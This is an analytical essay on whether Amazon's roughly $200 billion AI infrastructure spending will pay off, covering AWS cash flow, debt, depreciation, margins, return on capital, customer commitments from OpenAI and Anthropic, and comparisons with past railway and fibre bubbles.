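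If the equipment in the example brought in $3.5 billion in its first year and 26% less in each year after that, it would bring in $10.5 billion over five years. That is almost exactly what it would bring in if it earned $3.5 billion a year for three years and then stopped working. The fast progress that Jassy praises in his fourth claim could therefore reduce the returns in his fifth.

So far this hasn't happened, and rents for older Trainium chips rose during 2026. AWS also protects itself by signing customers to multi-year contracts. But chips are scarce, and in a shortage customers will pay well for almost anything that works. The evidence from Nvidia and CoreWeave also comes from this shortage. It won't be clear how much customers will pay for older chips until supply catches up with demand and they can choose between a five-year-old chip and a new one.

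Burry's accusation fits Amazon less well than some of its competitors, because Amazon had shortened its estimate of its servers' useful life ten months before he made the accusation. He could fairly reply that the new estimate of five years is still longer than the three Amazon used before 2020, and that Amazon's explanation for the change supports his argument.

If AWS bought $100 billion of chips and servers in 2026, depreciation would be $20 billion a year over five years, or $33 billion a year over three. The $13 billion difference, from one year's purchases alone, is nearly a fifth of AWS's annual operating income at its latest quarterly pace. If AWS bought the same amount in 2027 and 2028, the difference would grow to $40 billion a year.

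### Cash flow and debt through 2026

In April, Amazon's managers warned analysts that capital spending was growing faster than revenue, according to MarketBeat. The following table gives totals for the twelve months up to each date, based on the results that Amazon (2026) published in July and those it published in October.

| Twelve months to | Cash from operations | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow |
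|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $139.5 billion | $128.3 billion | $11.2 billion |
| March 2026 | $148.5 billion | $147.3 billion | $1.2 billion |
| June 2026 | $161.4 billion | $169.0 billion | −$7.6 billion |
| September 2026 | $168.3 billion | $210.7 billion | −$42.4 billion |

Cash from operations at Amazon's existing businesses grew 29% in the year to September, which is very fast for a company of its size, but capital spending grew 82%. Jassy described this pattern, and it also appears in the first four years of the example.

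The sudden drop between June and September partly reflects when Amazon pays its suppliers. In the year to June, the value of equipment Amazon had received but not yet paid for rose by $29.3 billion. If Amazon had paid for everything as it arrived, its free cash flow for that year would have been about −$37 billion instead of −$7.6 billion. Investors shocked by the October figure could have foreseen much of it from the July accounts.

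Amazon spent $43.2 billion on capital items in the first quarter, $53.1 billion in the second and $75.9 billion in the third, 鲍 reports, for a total of about $172 billion. Amazon has already raised its plan for the year once and still expects to spend about $220 billion, so fourth-quarter spending should drop to about $48 billion.

A 2025 US tax law is making Amazon's cash figures look a little better by letting companies deduct the full cost of qualifying equipment immediately instead of over several years. Amazon paid $12.3 billion in income taxes in 2024, $8.3 billion in 2025 and $6.6 billion in the year to June 2026, while its operating income kept rising. The law mostly moves deductions to earlier years, so Amazon will have fewer left for this equipment later.

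Amazon has borrowed to cover the gap. It raised $53.4 billion of long-term debt in the first quarter, according to its April results (Amazon, 2026), and another $13.6 billion in the second. Its long-term debt nearly doubled in six months, from $65.6 billion to $128.9 billion.

Amazon had $123.0 billion in cash and marketable securities both before and after this borrowing. Over those six months, it spent $24.9 billion more on operations and capital items than it took in, and put $39.8 billion into acquisitions and stakes in other companies. Together, these roughly equal the amount it borrowed. Free cash flow excludes the acquisitions and stakes, so it understates the cash used for Amazon's AI strategy, at least to the extent that the stakes are in AI companies such as Anthropic.

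Amazon can afford the debt for now. Its interest expense more than doubled in a year, to $1.3 billion in the second quarter, but that was only about a twentieth of operating income. Jassy told analysts in October that Amazon could fund the plan and that the plan would permanently change the company's size.

He also said that spending would rise "significantly" in 2027. If it rose by a quarter, to $275 billion, and cash from operations grew another 29% from its September level, to about $217 billion, Amazon would be $58 billion short. Cash from operations would have to grow by 63% to cover the spending. Amazon is therefore likely to keep borrowing or running down its cash through 2027, and this could happen even if all of Jassy's expectations about demand prove right.

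### AWS's margins in 2026

Jassy's case looks stronger when judged by profit. AWS's operating margin has been higher in every quarter of 2026 than in 2025 as a whole.

| Quarter | AWS revenue | AWS operating income | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2026 | $37.6 billion | $14.2 billion | 37.7% |
| Q2 2026 | $42.2 billion | $16.6 billion | 39.4% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.0 billion | $17.8 billion | 38.7% |

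The second-quarter margin includes the accounting gain on energy contracts, which added about 1.3 percentage points. Amazon signs agreements to buy electricity, some for 20 years, and has to revalue many of them every quarter as expected power prices change. These revaluations affect reported profit but bring in no cash. Without the gain, the margin would have been about 38.1%, and the third quarter would show a small rise instead of a dip, unless it also included a similar gain.

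These margins are high but not unprecedented. AWS's margin was 39.5% in the first quarter of 2025, then fell to 32.9% in the second. Sustaining margins during such a fast expansion is still impressive. AWS's operating expenses grew 28% in the first half of 2026, while its revenue grew 33%.

Much of the cost of the expansion hasn't yet reduced Amazon's reported profit. Amazon starts depreciating an asset only once it is in use. At the end of 2025 it had $71.7 billion of unfinished construction on its books, up from $46.6 billion a year earlier. AWS added $96.5 billion of property and equipment in 2025 but recorded only $21.5 billion of depreciation.

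Suppose AWS's share of 2026 capital spending is $160 billion, with $100 billion going to chips and servers that last five years and the rest to buildings and equipment that last 20 years on average. This would add roughly $23 billion a year in depreciation, slightly more than AWS's total depreciation in 2025.

If AWS's revenue grows by 40% in 2027, as Jassy forecasts, that will add about $70 billion. New depreciation would take a third of that, compared with a sixth of AWS's revenue in 2025. If AWS's other costs took the same share of new revenue as in 2025, the new business would have a margin of about 19% and would pull AWS's overall margin down to about 33%.

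That estimate is probably too pessimistic. AWS doesn't need twice as many salespeople or managers to rent out twice as many chips, and some of its older servers will be fully depreciated each year. Its own chips should also cost less than Nvidia's. But the estimate shows why a margin of nearly 39% in late 2026 is a poor guide to the margin in 2028.

### Estimating the return on capital

Even a margin that stayed at 39% wouldn't show whether the returns are good. That requires the return on invested capital:

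ROIC = operating income × (1 − tax rate) ÷ invested capital

Jassy said in Amazon's February results (2026) that he expected "strong long-term return on invested capital" from the $200 billion plan. He gave no number, and Amazon does not publish this return for AI or for AWS as a whole.

Amazon does report AWS's profit and, once a year, the value of AWS's assets, so an outsider can make a rough estimate of the return. The estimate below assumes a tax rate of 20% and uses AWS's average assets as its capital. For 2026, it doubles the profit from the first half and assumes that AWS accounted for about 76% of the rise in Amazon's property and equipment after depreciation, the same share as in 2025.

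| Period | After-tax operating income | Average assets | Estimated return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $31.9 billion | $132 billion | 24% |
| 2025 | $36.5 billion | $204 billion | 18% |
| First half of 2026, annualised | $49.2 billion | $286 billion | 17% |

A return of 17% is good. Amazon borrowed $15 billion in November 2025 at interest rates between 3.9% and 5.6% a year. Shareholders expect more than lenders do, but 17% would satisfy most of them.

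But this is an average across everything AWS owns, including storage and database services built over two decades. The return on the new money matters more for judging the current spending. From 2024 to 2025, AWS's average assets rose by about $72 billion and its after-tax profit by only $4.6 billion, a return of about 6% on the additional capital. From 2025 to the first half of 2026, assets rose by another $82 billion and annual profit by about $12.8 billion, a return of nearly 16%.

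The improvement is consistent with Jassy's explanation of the delay between spending and cash. In 2025 AWS paid for a lot of unfinished buildings and uninstalled equipment, and some of them started earning money in 2026. The improvement is also the best evidence in Amazon's accounts that the new investments are more than breaking even.

The estimate has serious limits. It can't separate AI from the rest of AWS, and the core services, which need less capital, may have supplied much of the extra profit. The asset values also depend on Amazon's depreciation schedule, so if the chips wear out or lose their value sooner than Amazon assumes, the true return is lower than 16%. But much of the capital was still tied up in construction in 2026, which makes the estimate too low.

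Amazon's net income is much less useful for judging these returns. It reached $62.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, more than three times the figure a year earlier, but the company also recorded $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mostly because its stake in Anthropic rose in value. That gain isn't a return on data centres, and operating income excludes it, which is a good reason to use operating income for ROIC.

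Amazon could settle much of this by publishing separate results for each year's investments. Shareholders could then see, for instance, how much AWS spent on AI equipment in 2024, what that equipment has earned since, and how much the price of renting it has changed. Jassy presumably has figures like these, or he couldn't say when the returns become attractive.

### The first AWS wave

As his remaining evidence, Jassy writes that Amazon went through the same cycle when AWS first grew quickly, "and liked the results." Earlier in the letter, he recalls a 2014 planning meeting, when AWS's spending was reducing free cash flow. A senior leader opened the meeting by asking, "Tell me again why we're doing this business?"

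The question was reasonable. AWS had cut its prices sharply that March, a day after Google cut its own, and its operating income barely changed over the year even though sales grew by half. Outsiders couldn't see those results until April 2015, when Amazon first reported AWS's results separately.

| Year | AWS sales | Property and equipment added | Additions as a share of sales | Operating margin |
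|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $4.6 billion | $4.3 billion | 92% | 10% |
| 2015 | $7.9 billion | $4.7 billion | 59% | 19% |
| 2016 | $12.2 billion | $5.2 billion | 42% | 25% |
| 2024 | $107.6 billion | $53.3 billion | 50% | 37% |
| 2025 | $128.7 billion | $96.5 billion | 75% | 35% |

The figures for the first wave support Jassy. In 2015 AWS's sales grew 70% while its additions to property and equipment grew only 9%, so revenue quickly caught up with spending. In 2018 AWS earned about $7.3 billion before tax on average assets of about $22 billion, a return of roughly 32%, compared with 22% in 2025. The 2018 return was also calculated under stricter accounting than AWS uses now, because it was still depreciating its servers over three years.

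The current wave of spending isn't unusually heavy for AWS's size. If AWS adds about $160 billion of property and equipment in 2026 on revenue of about $176 billion, those additions will equal 91% of revenue, almost the same share as in 2014.

The first wave, though, was small enough for the rest of Amazon to pay for it. The company reported free cash flow of $1.9 billion in 2014, partly because it leased many of its servers. It acquired about $4 billion of property and equipment through such leases that year, and if it had paid cash for all of it, free cash flow would have been about −$2 billion. The $42.4 billion shortfall is about 20 times as large, while sales are now only nine times what they were in 2014.

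Spending in the first wave also levelled off after only a year, which is when the margin recovered. This time spending rose steeply in 2024, 2025 and 2026, and Amazon expects another significant rise in 2027. Each extra year of growth delays when anyone can check the returns and increases the amount at risk if they are poor.

AWS also faced weaker competition in its first wave. There was a price war in 2014, but AWS was far larger than its rivals and customers had few good alternatives. Google Cloud and Azure are now big, profitable and growing at least as fast as AWS, so AWS will have less control over its prices when the shortage ends.

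A more recent precedent is Amazon's expansion during the pandemic, which Jassy doesn't mention in this part of the letter. Amazon roughly doubled the size of its warehouse and delivery network, and by early 2022 it had more space than it needed. Free cash flow was −$9.1 billion in 2021 and −$11.6 billion in 2022. Amazon then cut its capital spending by about $10 billion, sales grew enough to use the extra space, and free cash flow recovered to $36.8 billion in 2023.

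That episode is reassuring about Amazon's ability to survive a mistake, since it overbuilt, stopped, and recovered its cash flow within about a year. But a warehouse that was half empty in 2022 is nearly as useful in 2024, whereas an AI chip that sits idle for two years loses much of its value. AWS could wait for demand to catch up with its land, buildings and power connections, but not with its chips, so it helps that AWS orders chips only a few months before it needs them.

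## Customer commitments behind the spending

Building data centres two years ahead is less risky if customers have already committed to using them, and Jassy's sixth claim is that many have. "We're not investing approximately $200 billion in capex in 2026 on a hunch," he writes.

Jassy names only one customer commitment, OpenAI's, which is worth over $100 billion. He adds that other customers have signed agreements that Amazon hasn't announced, and that more are "deep in process". In the text on Amazon's site, he also says that much of what AWS spends in 2026 will start earning money in 2027 and 2028, and that customers have already made commitments for "a substantial portion of it".

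"Substantial" doesn't specify how much of the spending customers have committed to cover. If AWS's share of the year's capital spending is $160 billion, commitments for half of it would leave $80 billion without a customer, while commitments for four-fifths would leave $32 billion. An agreement that is deep in process isn't yet a commitment, but Jassy was right that more deals were coming. Within three weeks of the letter, Amazon had announced a commitment of over $100 billion from Anthropic and a large order from Meta.

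Jassy says these commitments make Amazon's capital spending "predictable". They make its revenue more predictable but don't fix its costs, so higher memory prices still pushed up its 2026 spending plan in July. According to Statementdog's summary of that month's earnings call, managers said new contracts will reflect the higher cost of components. This suggests that at least some older contracts don't, in which case AWS has to absorb the difference.

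### What a customer agrees to

In a typical long-term cloud contract, a customer promises to spend a minimum amount over several years in return for lower prices. If it spends less, it normally still owes the difference. Amazon hasn't published its contracts with OpenAI or Anthropic, so outsiders don't know how firm the minimums are or what it would cost either company to leave.

AWS counts a commitment in its backlog as soon as the customer signs, but it leaves out customers who pay as they go, however much they spend.

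Customers pay little of the money in advance. At the end of 2025, when the backlog was $244 billion, Amazon held about $25 billion in advance payments, including those for Prime memberships, according to its first-quarter filing (Amazon, 2026).

The rest depends on Amazon delivering what it promised. According to the same filing, the contracts with the two AI laboratories both include obligations about how AWS's chips perform. Amazon doesn't say what happens if the chips fall short, but a customer could presumably pay less or take less capacity. Some of the backlog therefore depends on Trainium chips performing as promised, including versions that aren't yet on sale.

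Delay is the simplest way for a commitment to lose value without anyone breaking the contract. If AWS opens a site a year late, it earns the revenue a year late. A struggling customer might also ask for more time, and AWS might well agree, because it would rather keep a huge customer than sue it. If OpenAI spread its $100 billion over twelve years instead of eight, AWS would receive $8.3 billion a year instead of $12.5 billion. The backlog would still include the full $100 billion, but the chips AWS had bought for OpenAI would age just as fast.

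The worst case is a customer that can't pay. For example, AWS might buy $10 billion of equipment for a customer that has agreed to five years of payments, which would leave AWS with $3.5 billion a year after running costs.

| What happens | Cash to AWS over five years | Gain or loss on the $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The customer pays for all five years | $17.5 billion | +$7.5 billion |
| It fails after two years, and a new customer brings in half as much | $12.3 billion | +$2.3 billion |
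| It fails after two years, and nobody else wants the equipment | $7.0 billion | −$3.0 billion |

A big AI company is most likely to fail when demand for AI is weak, and other AWS customers would then be cutting back too. Bankers call it wrong-way risk when a customer defaults just as the capacity it was renting loses its value. If one failed during today's shortage, AWS could probably find a new customer within weeks and might even charge more.

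Jassy's best answer to this is that most contracts for AI capacity run for at least five years. He said in July that AWS's servers and networking equipment take a little under three years on average to earn back their cost, so AWS profits on the equipment if the customer pays in full, whatever happens after the contract ends.

The contracts offer less protection for AWS's longer-term investments. Customers' long-term commitments had an average of 5.5 years left in March 2026, while AWS expects its data centres to last more than 30 years. Amazon reports that its energy contracts had about 15 years left on average, with most of the electricity due more than nine years from now. It can generally cancel an energy contract by paying a fixed penalty, but it's relying on customers who haven't signed contracts to use most of that power.

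### A backlog that nearly tripled in a year

AWS's backlog was $200 billion in September 2025, according to *Amazon Web Services Reports 34.6% Q3 Operating Margin on 20% Growth*. A year later it had risen to $578 billion, 鲍 reports.

| End of quarter | Backlog | Increase in the quarter | Largest commitment known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | $200 billion | | |
| Q4 2025 | $244 billion | $44 billion | OpenAI, $38 billion |
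| Q1 2026 | $364 billion | $120 billion | OpenAI, a further $100 billion |
| Q2 2026 | $496 billion | $132 billion | Anthropic, over $100 billion |
| Q3 2026 | $578 billion | $82 billion | |

The quarterly increases in the backlog are net of what customers used, so they understate how much customers signed. The backlog grew by $334 billion in the first nine months of 2026, about one and a half times Amazon's planned company-wide capital spending for the year. That compares revenue with costs, and the revenue also has to pay for electricity and staff, but the growth makes the claim of "a substantial portion" easy to believe.

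The backlog is a weaker guide to how fast AWS's revenue will grow, because customers have been signing longer contracts. In December 2025 AWS had $244 billion of commitments with an average of 4.1 years left, or roughly $60 billion a year. By March it had $364 billion with an average of 5.5 years left, or roughly $66 billion a year. The backlog grew 49% in those three months, but the annual revenue it implied grew only about 11%.

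If the average was still 5.5 years in September, the backlog would bring in about $105 billion a year. Jassy's forecast of 40% growth implies revenue of nearly $250 billion in 2027. These are rough figures, since customers don't spend evenly and short contracts run out first. AWS would still have to get much of its revenue from renewals, new contracts and customers who pay as they go.

### How much depends on OpenAI and Anthropic

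OpenAI has committed $138 billion to AWS in two stages, and Anthropic has committed at least $110 billion. Together, these commitments total at least $248 billion, or 43% of the September backlog.

The share could be lower, because both companies have already used some of their commitments and accountants may leave out conditional amounts. It could be higher if either has signed more since. Amazon doesn't publish a breakdown. US accounting rules require a company to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of its revenue, but Amazon's retail business is so large that an AWS customer could spend $70 billion a year without reaching that threshold.

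On the April earnings call, a Morgan Stanley analyst asked how broad the backlog was beyond the big AI labs. According to MarketBeat, Jassy said it had "reasonable breadth" and was "not just one customer or two customers". The backlog did not yet include Anthropic's new commitment, and OpenAI alone could have accounted for up to 38% of it.

Jassy's answer is true, but it would also be true of a backlog in which two customers held 43% and thousands of others shared the rest. The growth in the backlog without the laboratories is better evidence of breadth. Excluding their $248 billion, the September backlog would be $330 billion, 65% more than the entire backlog a year earlier. Other customers have clearly been signing large commitments too, unless the laboratories have made large ones that nobody has announced.

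One of those other customers is Meta, which agreed in April to use tens of millions of cores, the individual processing units on a chip, of Amazon's Graviton processors. Amazon says Meta will use them for the work its AI agents do on ordinary processors, such as generating code and carrying out multi-step tasks. Neither company has disclosed the price. In July, Amazon reported that commitments for Graviton had nearly tripled in one quarter, and the Meta deal probably explains much of that increase. Meta can pay for its computing from its advertising profits, so its commitment is safer than one from a young company that still needs investors.

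Commitments for Trainium are much more concentrated. Jassy told analysts in April that they exceeded $225 billion. If the $100 billion that OpenAI added and Anthropic's new commitment were both entirely for Trainium, they would make up about 90% of the total. The real share is probably smaller, since both contracts also cover other AWS services. Amazon said in October that Trainium commitments had grown more than 20-fold in a year, so nearly all of them are new.

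OpenAI has committed to using two gigawatts of Trainium capacity, starting in 2027, and Anthropic has committed to using up to five. Together, that is as much as seven gigawatts, nearly twice what AWS added in 2025, but Anthropic could use much less than five without breaking its commitment.

OpenAI's contract also gives a rough idea of what an AI laboratory pays per gigawatt. If its $100 billion buys two gigawatts for eight years, AWS will earn about $6 billion a year from each. The rate would be somewhat higher once the sites are full, because OpenAI will start with less than two gigawatts. In October 2025, AWS as a whole could have been earning as much as $17 billion a year per gigawatt. Its total capacity isn't public and the true average was probably lower, but the gap is wide. A laboratory buys computing in bulk and brings its own software, while a customer such as a bank also pays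 for databases, security and support. OpenAI's contract could still be a good one for AWS, depending on what a gigawatt of Trainium costs to build, which Amazon hasn't disclosed.

In October Jassy contrasted AWS's strategy with simply hosting GPUs or leasing out data-centre capacity for short periods. The contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic are probably the part of AWS that most resembles that kind of business, although they run for years and involve Amazon's own chips.

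### Amazon's stakes in its two biggest AI customers

Amazon is also investing in both laboratories. Critics call such deals circular because Amazon invests in a company, the company promises to buy computing from AWS, and Amazon then cites that promise as evidence of demand.

Amazon invested $8 billion in Anthropic between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes, which are loans that can convert into shares. In April 2026 it bought $5 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more. Amazon releases this additional money in stages as it delivers computing capacity under their contract, and gets new notes or shares in return. This is the closest link between investment and sales in either deal, because Anthropic gets the money as its computing bills start to arrive.

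Newsquawk's *Amazon (AMZN) invested USD 10bln in Anthropic non-voting preferred stock* (2026) puts the total for the second quarter at $10 billion. The extra $5 billion may have come from Amazon's option to invest that much in later funding rounds, which would reduce the $20 billion by the same amount.

Amazon bought $15 billion of OpenAI shares in the first quarter of 2026 and agreed to buy $35 billion more if OpenAI reaches certain milestones or lists its shares on a US stock market. The agreement lapses if Amazon hasn't invested the money by the end of 2028. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) notes that Amazon is therefore only certain to pay the $15 billion, although headlines in February reported $50 billion. It cites a Financial Times report that the milestone is artificial general intelligence, a term with no agreed definition. A listing is much easier to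 recognise, and it would oblige Amazon to find $35 billion, possibly in a year when its capital spending already exceeds its cash from operations.

### One dollar around the loop

Suppose Amazon pays Anthropic $1 for new shares, and Anthropic spends it on AWS.

If Amazon invests $1 in Anthropic and Anthropic spends it on AWS, Amazon's free cash flow includes the payment but not the investment, because it excludes money spent on stakes in other companies. The payment adds $1 to AWS's revenue and $1 to Amazon's cash from operations. At AWS's average margin in the third quarter, about 61 cents of that dollar covers costs and 39 cents is operating income.

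Amazon now has its dollar back and owns $1 of Anthropic shares, and it has supplied computing that cost it 61 cents. In effect, it bought the shares with computing. That is an excellent trade if Anthropic does well, but if Anthropic fails, AWS will have given the computing away, even though it reported a profit on it.

If other investors later pay twice as much as Amazon did for similar Anthropic shares, Amazon records a gain of $1 for every $1 it invested, without receiving any cash. The higher valuation also makes it easier for Anthropic to raise more money, some of which it can spend on AWS.

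None of this is improper, since AWS does supply the computing and Amazon discloses the terms. A tractor maker that lends a farmer the price of a tractor has also made a real sale, but whether it gets its money back depends on the harvest. That sale is weaker evidence of demand for tractors than a cash sale.

### Paper gains

Gains from Anthropic have made Amazon's net income very hard to interpret. In the first quarter of 2026, they came to $16.8 billion before tax. About $12.3 billion came from a rise in the price of Anthropic shares Amazon already held. Amazon recorded the other $4.5 billion when it converted some of its Anthropic notes into shares. The notes had gained that value earlier, but accounting rules kept the gain out of profit until the conversion.

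The Next Web's *Amazon’s best quarter in years was half-built on a $16.8 billion paper gain from Anthropic* explains that Amazon has to revalue its stake in Anthropic whenever a large funding round sets a new price. "Half-built" slightly exaggerates, since the gain was about two-fifths of Amazon's pre-tax profit. The phrase would have understated the effect in the second quarter, when other income, mostly from Anthropic, was $53.4 billion, nearly twice Amazon's operating income.

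A gain from Anthropic can also make the next year's profit look weaker by comparison. Amazon's net income fell 2.4% in the third quarter, although AWS's operating income rose 55%. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) reports that Amazon attributed the fall to the comparison with a year earlier, when a $9.5 billion gain from Anthropic had raised profit.

Amazon leaves these gains out of both operating income and cash from operations, so they don't inflate the figures Jassy relies on. At the end of March, Amazon valued its Anthropic stake, which had cost $8 billion, at $74.2 billion. If Anthropic lists its shares and the price holds up, Amazon could eventually sell some of them to pay for data centres.

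### How much of the money is Amazon's own

Amazon has promised Anthropic and OpenAI much less than they have committed to spend on AWS, which weakens the objection that the money is circular. It has paid or promised about $33 billion to Anthropic and $50 billion to OpenAI, including conditional amounts. The $83 billion total is about a third of the two laboratories' $248 billion in commitments. By the end of June, Amazon had paid at least $33 billion, about 13% of those commitments.

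Even if the laboratories spent every dollar they received from Amazon on AWS, they would have to find at least two-thirds of the money for their AWS commitments from other sources. Some of Amazon's money surely goes to other suppliers, since most of Anthropic's computing commitments, which total at least $389.9 billion, are with them.

Anthropic now gets far more money from its customers than from Amazon. Customers paid it about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, almost as much as the $18 billion Amazon had invested over three years. At Anthropic's November run rate of $81 billion a year, its $110 billion commitment to AWS equals about 16 months of revenue. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that the demand is an illusion created by investors.

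The reply is weaker for all of Anthropic's commitments together, which equal nearly five years of revenue at the November rate. Anthropic can pay for them only if it keeps growing, raises more money or spreads the payments over many years. Revenue also has to cover salaries and other expenses, so comparing it only with computing bills makes both laboratories look safer than they are.

OpenAI is in a tighter financial position. Its annualized revenue was above $40 billion in August, and the $100 billion it added to its AWS contract averages $12.5 billion a year, nearly a third of that. It also owes AWS the earlier $38 billion and has other suppliers to pay. It depends more on investors, some of which are also its suppliers. Amazon provided or promised $50 billion of the $110 billion round that OpenAI announced in February, and Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI uses, was another main backer. By March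 the round had grown to $122 billion.

Some of the laboratories' revenue also comes from Amazon. Jassy said in July that Amazon itself uses the models on Bedrock, and Amazon's agreement with OpenAI gives it access to services built on OpenAI's models. The amounts are not public, but they are unlikely to be large compared with what other customers pay.

The larger danger for Amazon is having several kinds of exposure to the same two companies. If Anthropic got into trouble, AWS could lose a customer with at least $110 billion of commitments, and Amazon's stake would fall in value. AWS would also have to find new users for many Trainium chips, probably in a weak market. Amazon says in its filing that the most it could lose on such investments is generally their current value plus any funding it has promised. For Anthropic and OpenAI, that came to about $124 billion at the end of March, before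 the new Anthropic deal. The figure doesn't include the data centres and chips that AWS is buying to serve them.

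## Whether AI is overhyped or a bubble

Amazon's exposure to Anthropic and OpenAI will seriously harm it only if the AI boom ends badly, which Jassy doesn't expect. He says AI is neither over-hyped nor in a bubble, and he offers one list of claims to support both denials. But either charge could be true without the other.

A technology is overhyped if it does less than people claim. A bubble exists if prices or investment are higher than future earnings can justify. Investors can create one by paying too much for shares, as can companies by overbuilding, or adding more capacity than customers will pay for.

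Suppose investors value an AI company at $1 trillion and expect to earn 10% a year. If it pays no dividends, it has to be worth about $1.6 trillion after five years. At 20 times annual profit, that requires a profit of about $80 billion a year. If the company earns $40 billion instead, a profit very few companies have ever made, its shares are worth $800 billion at the same multiple. The investors have lost a fifth of their money, even if the products did everything the company promised.

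### Railways and fibre-optic cables

British railway shares crashed in the late 1840s, even though railways went on to change where people lived and worked. The shares had roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, and Parliament approved thousands of miles of new lines. By 1847, railway building took up about 7% of Britain's national income. The companies built too many lines at too high a cost, including some between towns that already had one, and by 1850 the shares had lost around two-thirds of their peak value. The network had still grown from about 2,000 miles to about 6,000 since 1843.

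The railway boom also shows how commitments can fail. Investors typically paid a tenth or less of a share's price up front and owed the rest whenever the company asked for it. In 1845 those promises made the railways' building plans look well funded. When the companies asked for the money over the next two years, many shareholders had to sell other shares to pay, which pushed prices down further.

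American telecoms companies overbuilt in the late 1990s, when they laid tens of millions of miles of optical fibre. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, estimated that it was doubling about once a year. Over three years, traffic would grow nearly 2,000-fold at the first rate and eightfold at the second. Engineers were also learning to send far more data through each fibre.

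By 2002, less than 3% of the fibre was in use, according to the research firm TeleGeography. Global Crossing, which had built a worldwide network, filed for bankruptcy that January with about $12 billion of debt. A Singaporean company later bought 61.5% of the reorganised business for $250 million.

Internet traffic doubled every year, which was a huge success, but network builders had planned for much faster growth. AI companies could make the same mistake. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue more than tripled in the first eight months of 2026. If cloud companies build for the same growth again and revenue only doubles each year, they will have far too many chips.

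Mark Zuckerberg made a similar point in September 2025, in remarks collected in Kiplinger's *What Tech Leaders Have Said About an AI Bubble*. He said railways and fibre usually proved even more valuable than their promoters had expected, but that the builders took on too much debt and many went out of business when demand arrived a couple of years late.

### Bezos's "industrial bubble"

Jassy says AI is not a bubble, but Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, had called it "a kind of industrial bubble" at a conference in Turin in October 2025 (Free Malaysia Today, *AI in an ‘industrial bubble’ but will benefit society, says Bezos*, 2025). As an example, Bezos said investors were giving six-person teams with no product a couple of billion dollars.

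Jeff Bezos called the AI boom a bubble, but he didn't mean that AI was overhyped. He contrasted industrial bubbles with banking crises such as 2008, which he called "just bad". He argued that in an industrial bubble many investors lose money but society keeps the inventions. Female Invest's *Jeff Bezos hails AI boom as ‘good’ kind of bubble* gives two of his examples: fibre-optic cable that outlasted the companies that laid it, and life-saving drugs from the 1990s biotech boom.

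The argument is good when applied to society as a whole, but it gives shareholders little reassurance. The comparison with fibre is also imperfect, because idle AI chips lose value much faster than unused cable.

Bezos has since become a large participant in the boom. In November 2025, a month after the Turin conference, he co-founded Prometheus, which is developing AI for engineering and manufacturing. By June 2026 it had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion and had hundreds of employees but no released product, according to 财联社's *贝索斯驳斥“AI抢饭碗”论* (2026). That month he predicted that AI would cause labour shortages, not mass unemployment, as The Business Times' *AI will lead to labour shortages, Amazon founder Bezos says* (2026) reported. This prediction is compatible with his view that investors are overpaying, because it concerns what AI will do rather than what AI companies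 are worth.

### What the six claims support

Jassy doesn't say which of his claims support which answer. The table matches them up.

| Jassy's claim | Question it bears on | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Record adoption | Hype | How much users gain from AI |
| Companies choose AWS | Amazon's share of the market | How big the market will be |
| Demand exceeds capacity | Overbuilding | Demand after every provider's new sites open |
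| Amazon's own chips | Margins and returns | Whether AWS can keep the savings when rivals cut prices |
| Spending comes before cash | Margins and returns | A way to recognise a bad investment in its early years |
| Customer commitments | Overbuilding | Whether customers can pay in a downturn |

His claim that AI isn't overhyped therefore depends on adoption alone. The prediction that AI will reinvent every customer experience can't support it, because the debate about hype is over whether to believe such predictions.

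The capacity shortage and signed contracts give better support to Jassy's claim that AI isn't a bubble. But both describe AWS, and an industry can be at risk even when each company in it looks safe. Anthropic, for example, has made commitments to several suppliers. If its growth disappointed, they could all have spare capacity at once, despite their signed contracts.

In the six claims, Jassy gives no view on whether investors are paying too much for shares in Amazon, Nvidia or any other company, which is what many people mean when they ask whether AI is a bubble.

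### What "at least for Amazon" concedes

The qualifier leaves open whether the rest of the industry is overbuilding. It also leaves open whether Amazon's shareholders could lose money while the company does well, as has happened before. In his letter about the year 2000, Bezos wrote that Amazon's shares had fallen more than 80% since his previous letter. Sales had grown from $1.64 billion to $2.76 billion, and he wrote that the company was in a stronger position than ever. He was right about the company, but anyone who bought shares at the peak in December 1999 didn't break even until 2009.

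An industry bust could hurt Amazon even if Amazon didn't overbuild. Suppose AWS builds exactly what its customers want, but its competitors build 30% too much. A competitor with idle chips would gain from renting them out at any price above the cost of running them. AWS's customers would then ask for similar prices when they renewed their contracts, so AWS would earn less.

Amazon's biggest AI customers depend on investors' confidence, and so does the value of its stakes in them. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, so the value of Amazon's stake now changes daily with the share price.

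A bust could also help Amazon in some ways, by letting it buy sites, power connections and equipment from bankrupt builders, much as a Singaporean company bought into Global Crossing. The qualifier is easiest to defend over the long run, because Amazon has other businesses and can afford to wait.

### Is AI overhyped?

The case that AI is not overhyped has become much stronger since April. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). Mathematics has also progressed quickly. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), LessWrong writer djbinder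 counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than in the previous 33 years combined.

Amazon has its own example, which Jassy gave in an October interview that Huxiu's *亚马逊CEO 深度访谈* (2026) translated. He said that six engineers had rebuilt the core of Bedrock in 76 days, a job that would once have taken 40 people a year. If that comparison is right, AI cut the labour by a factor of about 32. Jassy could only estimate how long the old way would have taken, but even a factor of eight would be remarkable.

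In the same interview, though, Jassy blamed the cost of inference for the slow spread of AI to companies' central production systems. He thinks that cost has to fall by a factor of ten before such uses become common. If AI chips offered 35% more work per dollar each year, roughly the gain he claims for Trainium3, a tenfold improvement would take nearly eight years. Better models and software should make it much quicker. Still, the need for such a large reduction is a major qualification to his claim in the letter that AI appears to be moving ten times faster than electricity did.

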